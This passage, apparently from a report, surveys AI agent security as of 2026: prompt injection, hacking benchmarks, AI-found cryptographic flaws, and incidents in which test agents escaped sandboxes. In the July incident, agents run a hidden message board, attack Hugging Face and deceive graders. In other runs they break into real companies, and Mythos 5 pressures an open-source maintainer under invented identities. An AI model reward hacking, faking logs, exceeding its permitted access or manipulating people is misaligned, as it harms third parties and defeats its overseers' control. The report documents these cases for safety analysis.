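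Prompt injection requires much less of an attacker, who only has to put some text where an agent will read it. A successful injection gives the attacker temporary use of whatever permissions the agent has. The agent might forward private files, change a payment or, as in OpenAI's demonstration, resign on its user's behalf, while appearing to do the job it was given. The user may find out only when the consequences arrive. A log would record every action, but each would carry the user's own credentials and might look legitimate to anyone checking it quickly.

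An attacker who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions gains its access to the owner's mailbox, code or customer database, but does not get a more capable model. An agent built on Fable still has Fable's safeguards, so the classifiers that screen open requests for help designing a weapon should also screen hidden ones.

By some measures, models have become harder to fool. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. But its overall resistance to malicious attacks on agents was broadly similar to that of two earlier models, and it scored between them on tests of coding and computer use. Anthropic also tests its models against attackers who adapt, and through a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks. These tests are more informative than a fixed list of old tricks,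 which a model could learn to recognise.

An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when the success rate is very low. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one success, so persistence alone could explain the 5–6% that adaptive attackers achieved.

An attacker can plant the same instruction for many people's agents at once, and a trick that works on one copy of a model may well work on most of the others. But the first victims may report the attack, and the developer can then block the instruction for everybody.

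It would be worse if the agents passed the instruction on. An agent that can send email can write to other people's agents, and some of the agents in the July 2026 incidents joined an attack because others were already taking part. An attacker might then need to deceive only a few agents directly.

### Break-ins at the AI companies

All of this depends partly on how well AI companies protect themselves, and in October 2026 two of the biggest had embarrassing failures.

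The first involved Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting project. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on The Washington Post, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems after running for less than twelve hours. The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

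Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems but had not compromised model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

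Each side had an interest in its own version, since a security startup benefits from a dramatic break-in and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But they agree on the main fact, that AI agents got into a leading AI company through its suppliers. Salary records will not help an attacker run Claude. Internal messages might be more useful, because they can show who has access to what and sometimes contain passwords.

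The case at OpenAI involved an employee. On 30 September, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, and OpenAI then installed one. The FBI says the new camera later filmed an engineer entering and checking behind the television. Other cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although the engineer was not authorized to use the room. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October.

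The engineer is charged with attempting to intercept spoken conversations. The criminal complaint gives no motive, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report from the Chinese outlet Ifeng. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

There is no public evidence that either case exposed model weights, though the main source in both cases is the company's own statement. Both companies noticed something within days, and no one has shown that either attacker was trying to take the weights. The two cases are therefore better evidence about the security of the companies' offices and business software than about the security of their best-guarded files.

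### Crime or catastrophe

At present, attackers could use these routes mostly for ordinary crime, such as fraud, blackmail and data theft. Prompt injection is the easiest route and probably the least dangerous, because the attacker can do only what the agent's permissions allow. To cause a catastrophe this way, an attacker would need an agent with access to something like laboratory equipment or the code that trains the next AI system. The danger could grow a lot if companies give their agents broader permissions, even if the models become no more capable.

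Poisoning could affect far more agents at once, because every copy of a poisoned model has the same backdoor. One trigger could turn agents against their owners in thousands of unconnected companies on the same day. But the attacker has to choose the behaviour before training, without knowing where the model will be deployed or what it will have access to. Giving misaligned answers in a conversation is also much easier than carrying out a long, competent attack.

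Stealing a model's weights already looks more serious than ordinary crime. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A thief could remove the remaining safeguards and offer that help to anyone. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

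*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2, which gives some idea of how near the next threshold is. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, the best one came from a team of phage experts, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. It evidently saved people a lot of time, but mostly on plans that graders did not expect to work. A model without those errors of judgement would be much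 more dangerous if its weights were stolen.

Skill at AI research would also matter, because a thief could use the stolen model to build a better one. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI research inside Anthropic is moving about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times as fast. A government with plenty of chips could get a similar boost from a stolen copy, but a criminal gang with a few servers could not. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the company's threshold for risk from AI research ability.

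Hacking ability makes all these routes easier. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released by September 2026. Someone who stole such a model could use it to break into other systems, including those that hold the next model's weights or training data.

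## How good AI has become at hacking

The security veteran's 2022 remark that skilled testers almost always reach their objective was about humans. The argument also requires AI systems to be good enough attackers. An intruder usually has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, move from the first computer to the one that matters, and go unnoticed long enough to finish. An AI that can't do the first two steps can use a stolen password instead, but then it depends on someone's carelessness.

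### Finding flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) gave AI agents descriptions of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects and asked for an input that would trigger each one. Agents also searched 431 open-source projects freely and found 25 zero-days. Within a year, the best models scored about as high on the test using known vulnerabilities as its design allowed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found no public test of finding flaws in source code that could still separate the best models.

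The review therefore had to use indirect evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026 and gave to selected organisations to secure their software. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in usage credits, so these organisations may simply have searched much harder than before. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as being as good as elite security researchers. A startup, AISLE, claimed that even some small free models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it.

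Mythos Preview's weakest result was on curl, a code library for transferring data that people and several AI tools had already checked many times. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because earlier models were already good at it. Mythos Preview improved more clearly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious, which saves a lot of human checking. The curl case also suggests that well-maintained code can have few flaws left that current AI can find, which helps anyone who has to secure a small amount of software. But curl is only one library, and later models are stronger.

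The security company Irregular tested one of those later models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in cooperation with OpenAI and described the tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In one test, FrontierCyber, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
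|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The labels are a poor guide to difficulty below the top level, since both models did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. Some challenges only require exploiting a known flaw, so the score mixes finding flaws with exploiting them. But GPT-6 Astra did find zero-days, including one in the latest version of a widely used database system and one in a common browser. The browser exploit worked with the browser's sandbox switched off, and a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

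### Making a working exploit

Many flaws only make a program crash, and it takes skill to use such a flaw to take control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill with 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run code with privileges it should not have, and prove this by retrieving a secret it could not read without them.

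A second AI checks that the agent used the flaw it was given and not an easier one nearby. The researchers tested two such judges against human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. In the main experiment, each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the model's safeguards and several standard software defences switched off. The researchers then switched the software defences on and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved.

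| Model | Broke in through any flaw | Broke in through the given flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 tasks, which is 17% of the total but a larger share of what was possible, because many of the flaws can't give an attacker control at all. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can, which would put Mythos Preview at about 27% of the achievable total. The official score also leaves out 69 tasks in which the model broke in through a different flaw, which would be just as useful to a real intruder. When the researchers allowed six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making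 progress after half an hour.

In other ways the score overstates how well AI can hack. Somebody else had already found the flaw, and ordinary defences stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits. The tasks don't cover Windows or phones. Attacking an organisation also takes more than a working exploit for one program.

With OpenAI's usual safety filters on, GPT-5.5 solved none of the ExploitGym tasks, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it could use a single tool. The ExploitGym scores were measured with the filters off, so they are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the same model, and a better guide to what a thief with stolen weights could do. Agents taking ExploitGym with the filters off have since escaped their test environment.

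Mythos Preview was a real jump in AI's ability to exploit vulnerabilities, though the exact size of the jump is uncertain. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly of exploit-making, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the earlier scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the two models, which could explain why they had seemed equally good to sceptics.

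Other models soon went further. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a related benchmark, ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. ExploitBench is harder than the main ExploitGym test in one respect, because standard defences are switched on, but it consists of only 41 browser flaws that experts already knew or strongly suspected could give an attacker control. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at first limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

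### Moving through a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for attack practice. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

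These networks were easy targets because they had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers had built in a route to the goal. AISI therefore limited its conclusion from the first test to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported.

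AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's computer security authority. On 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route for attackers to find. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two Astra models had to work out new techniques and build some of their own tools, something AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

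*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model completed the test 12 times in a row. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the five hours in the title were presumably a fast run. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would produce such a streak about 1 time in 20. But at $168 per attempt, an attacker can afford occasional failures.

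AISI described several weaknesses of the test, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models' safeguards were off. Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no human or AI was responding to intrusions. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it clashed with the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Because of that mistake, the result is better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of how well they can break in from outside.

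The range was also harder than many real networks in one way, because it was small and new and had none of the forgotten accounts and neglected old machines that human testers usually find. AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

Irregular's tests also show AI getting better at hacking. On ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. In shorter simulated network attacks, it succeeded every time.

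AISI also measures progress by the longest tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* cites an estimate that this length had doubled in 4.7 months, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. At that pace, it would grow nearly sixfold in a year. The measure is starting to fail for the most capable models. AISI had capped how much text each model could process, and the models would otherwise have succeeded too often for a reliable estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

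These abilities don't stay with the leading companies for long. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's tests, models whose weights anyone can download are about seven months behind the best closed models on The Last Ones. A full-length run with the cheapest downloadable model cost $1.19. But British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was well below the best models at both exploits and network attacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

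### Staying unnoticed

AI may have improved least at avoiding detection, the hacking skill for which researchers have the least evidence of improvement. The newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did better on everything else Irregular measured.

It's hard to say how much this protects a real organisation, because that depends on whether anyone is watching. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent human testers against two organisations at the same time, using the same methods. At one, staff took the affected machines offline after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

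An AI that needs 15 hours to cross a network would struggle against the first organisation but have an easy time against the second. The testers did eventually reach the most sensitive systems at both organisations. No public test has yet put a model like GPT-6.2 Astra against a good, alert team of human defenders on a realistic network. Such a test would be the most useful missing measurement for people who rely on catching a disobedient AI in the act.

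### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Most software bugs are mistakes in a particular program, and its maker can fix them with an update. A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves where it came from, can affect thousands of programs at once. Those programs may all follow the algorithm perfectly, so a formal proof that their code is correct wouldn't help. Experts have to agree on a different algorithm, and then everyone has to install it. The new algorithm can't protect old messages that somebody has already copied in the hope of decrypting them later.

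Many barriers around an AI system rely on cryptography. It protects stored weights and credentials, and lets a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. When several barriers use the same algorithm, a flaw in it would be another weakness they share.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team had designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, but it was still experimental, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to roughly its square root.

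The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to develop and check the attack. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), humans mostly managed the project and verified calculations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise. But they chose the targets and refused to let the model give up or switch to easier ones, so this attack was less autonomous than the one on Zero Energy. Willison (2026) reproduces some of their prompts, including a complaint that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try".

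The weakness in HAWK put nobody's data at risk, because HAWK was a candidate in a public review meant to find such weaknesses. An earlier candidate had been broken on a laptop in about an hour. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the attack does not break the full version. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), considered the two results very different in quality. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green also thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world is replacing its older algorithms anyway and AI can help test the new ones. The exception, for Green, would be if AI can solve all the hard problems cryptography relies on.

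In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws don't affect the US government's new standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

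Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms in which their models found flaws and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders can't tell which encryption is weaker than they thought. On 2 December three US federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice that day from one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief (2026).

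The companies' plans are probably more informative than this wording. Both had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones. The internal safeguards matter because the model that made a discovery could presumably make it again, even if the companies keep the discovery secret.

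## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, to measure how well its newest models could hack. Some of the agents taking the test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking a real organisation without permission. The problem developed over two months, and people at OpenAI saw parts of it several times before the break-in.

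### Notes in the package store

Most of the agents had no approved way to contact one another and often had no internet access. But many could use OpenAI's internal package store, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software.

It began during training, when agents were given tasks that could not be done. The agent that failed to get its spreadsheet files on 8 May happened to leave a file in the store. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, wrote a note there asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not have to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them one shared set of credentials for the store that let them leave files for each other.

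On 26 May, agents found a flaw that let them use the store, which had its own internet access, to fetch outside material. At about the same time, an internal team noticed both the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but training continued.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw, unknown to JFrog, to make themselves administrators of the store. The next day a security tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alarm. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's report gives this advice but not the reasoning behind it. Because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, the staff may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was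 working.

On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store and it went down. This time the responders found an administrator account that no human had created. They took the store offline on 5 July, replaced it with a clean copy, blocked the route the agents had used, removed the shared credentials from new runs and told JFrog about the flaw. Rebuilding the store also happened to erase the message board. Some people evidently knew about the board, but the leaders of the response did not realise that it existed or why it mattered.

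Testing resumed on 7 July. The security team had repaired a server, but nobody had dealt with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model while the message board was running, and now gave it another set of tasks, some of them impossible.

### The break-in

The repairs held for less than two days. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and by that evening they had made a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

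On 9 July two agents separately gained control of the virtual machines that were supposed to contain them. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package store instead. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which someone had left in a public dataset, and posted them for the other agents.

The agents still had to get past Hugging Face's defenses. On 11 July, a flaw in how its servers handled uploaded datasets exposed some of the company's credentials, and later that day a second flaw let an agent run commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories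 and copied private test data, some of which they stored where the public could see it.

OpenAI did not notice any of this at the time and did not deliberately end it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process killed their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

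Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July and concerned a different attack, this one on OpenAI's own network. Agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package store's credentials. While cleaning up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI stopped the tests and told the public on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents on the internet without permission.

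### Why the agents did it

In training, agents had often earned rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing tool that let it reach the original, copied the library and got a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on.

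The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, they make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more than its customers can buy, to measure the most they could do.

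The agents could have had full marks within hours, because they worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret answers and so had the answer to any task. But they had also read the published paper on the test, and expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them for not using the flaw they were given. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents spent days trying to deceive the one they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how that grader worked.

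Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). The main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60 cases and finding solutions or records in about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking up answers. The difference matters in practice because a check meant to discourage cheating also gave these agents a reason to hide it.

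OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, only a few per cent of the total. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. One reason is that agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. They also adopted goals from each other. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

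OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and thinks this habit carried over to agents that should have been working alone. Some agents became coordinators. One, whose name for itself began with PHASEONE, sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. One agent did so after its recruiter argued that the agent had already spoiled its chance of passing and that the experiment's result could save hundreds of others.

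### Agents that refused

A few agents refused to take part. One decided that the datasets it had found were part of a malicious attack and stayed away, and OpenAI quotes others that called the hacking unethical and declined. Some of the agents that did take part still ruled out certain actions. When one asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another, which had found the Hugging Face credentials the day before the attack, vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

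Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and did it anyway. None alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it, and these decided that reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. The lack of an easy way to report looks simple to fix.

The agents aimed to hide things from the automatic grader more than from people. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent faked results so that it seemed to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI's report states that no such attempt the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the company was referring to different records. Anyone who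 relies on logs to catch a disobedient agent would want to know which records OpenAI meant.

### Why the barriers failed together

The package store was the only approved outside connection for many sandboxes. The agents used it to exchange messages, share files and reach the internet, so one weak service broke their isolation from both each other and the outside world. The shared credentials made this worse because every agent could read what any other agent left there. JFrog did not know about the flaws, so OpenAI could not have installed a fix, but OpenAI could have assumed that the store would have undiscovered flaws.

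OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but OpenAI had not switched it on for these tests. According to OpenAI, the version it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI has worked on recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so this test may make the system look better than it is. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since the people who received the 27 June alert let the run continue.

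After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model taking ExploitGym would compromise computers outside its task. OpenAI uses short, general instructions when testing research models. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model instead ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get, which tell it to stay within bounds. A separate AI reviewer, also available to customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tried it on.

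This is encouraging, because clear instructions take almost no effort to write. But even a hundredfold drop would not have ruled out the attack, because about 7 of the 700 attackers would have remained if everything else had stayed the same. That might have been too few to get the board going, but a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers, so seven might have been enough.

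### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to studying the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they saw came from the last week. This period excluded the first message board, the internet access in May, and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were good enough. The public has only OpenAI's account of most of what they did not examine.

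They could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could remove private information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided.

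The investigators needed the computing power because nobody could read the records in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

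The figures on scale are fairly reliable. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent or script in their collection, which suggests that they had nearly all the relevant agents by the end. Two weeks earlier, they had been working with about 30% of the activity. The classification of motives is much less certain because they did not have time to check it in detail.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

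OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

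All six runs came from exercises hosted by Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. The models had to break into an imaginary company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The internet connection was actually open, so no model had to escape, and none used a sophisticated attack.

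In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and set out to publish it on PyPI, the public repository for Python code. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a phone number, but eventually found an email provider that did not ask for one. In about an hour, the package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.

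The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

The third model, which was unreleased, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic finds it hopeful that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not an experiment. Newer models also did not always behave better, since Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7 and did the most elaborate damage.

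Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026), in which one of its models exploited a vulnerability after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The News reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Irregular said that the cause was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. One mistake at Irregular thus affected two of its customers, as a flaw in a shared sandbox would.

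### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so about 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included at least one, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, though, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

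In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour on a real person without instructions to do so. In other incidents, agents sent files to strangers and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

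This began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several cases had come close to it and that alert people, rather than technical barriers, had prevented it.

In some runs, the prompt wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution, which may have pushed the agents towards forbidden ones. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed for the task. Nobody had told them what they must not do online, a point in AISI's technical report that Out-Law also highlights.

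| Tests | How agents reached real systems | Relevant instructions | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | They broke out through the package store | Use only the flaw you were given | An alert about a later attack on OpenAI itself |
| Anthropic, from April | A connection left open by mistake | You have no internet access | A review after OpenAI's announcement |
| AISI, July | Access granted on purpose | No explicit limits on internet use | General network monitoring, within three days |

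Less is known about the cases that came to light in the autumn. In October Willison (2026) quoted a report from the Australian parliament about a "Medicare breach" involving OpenAI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer says the company has since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. Willison also classifies a set of test edits to public wikis as accidental cyberattacks. The edits seem to have begun on 11 and 12 May.

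### How often agents cheat

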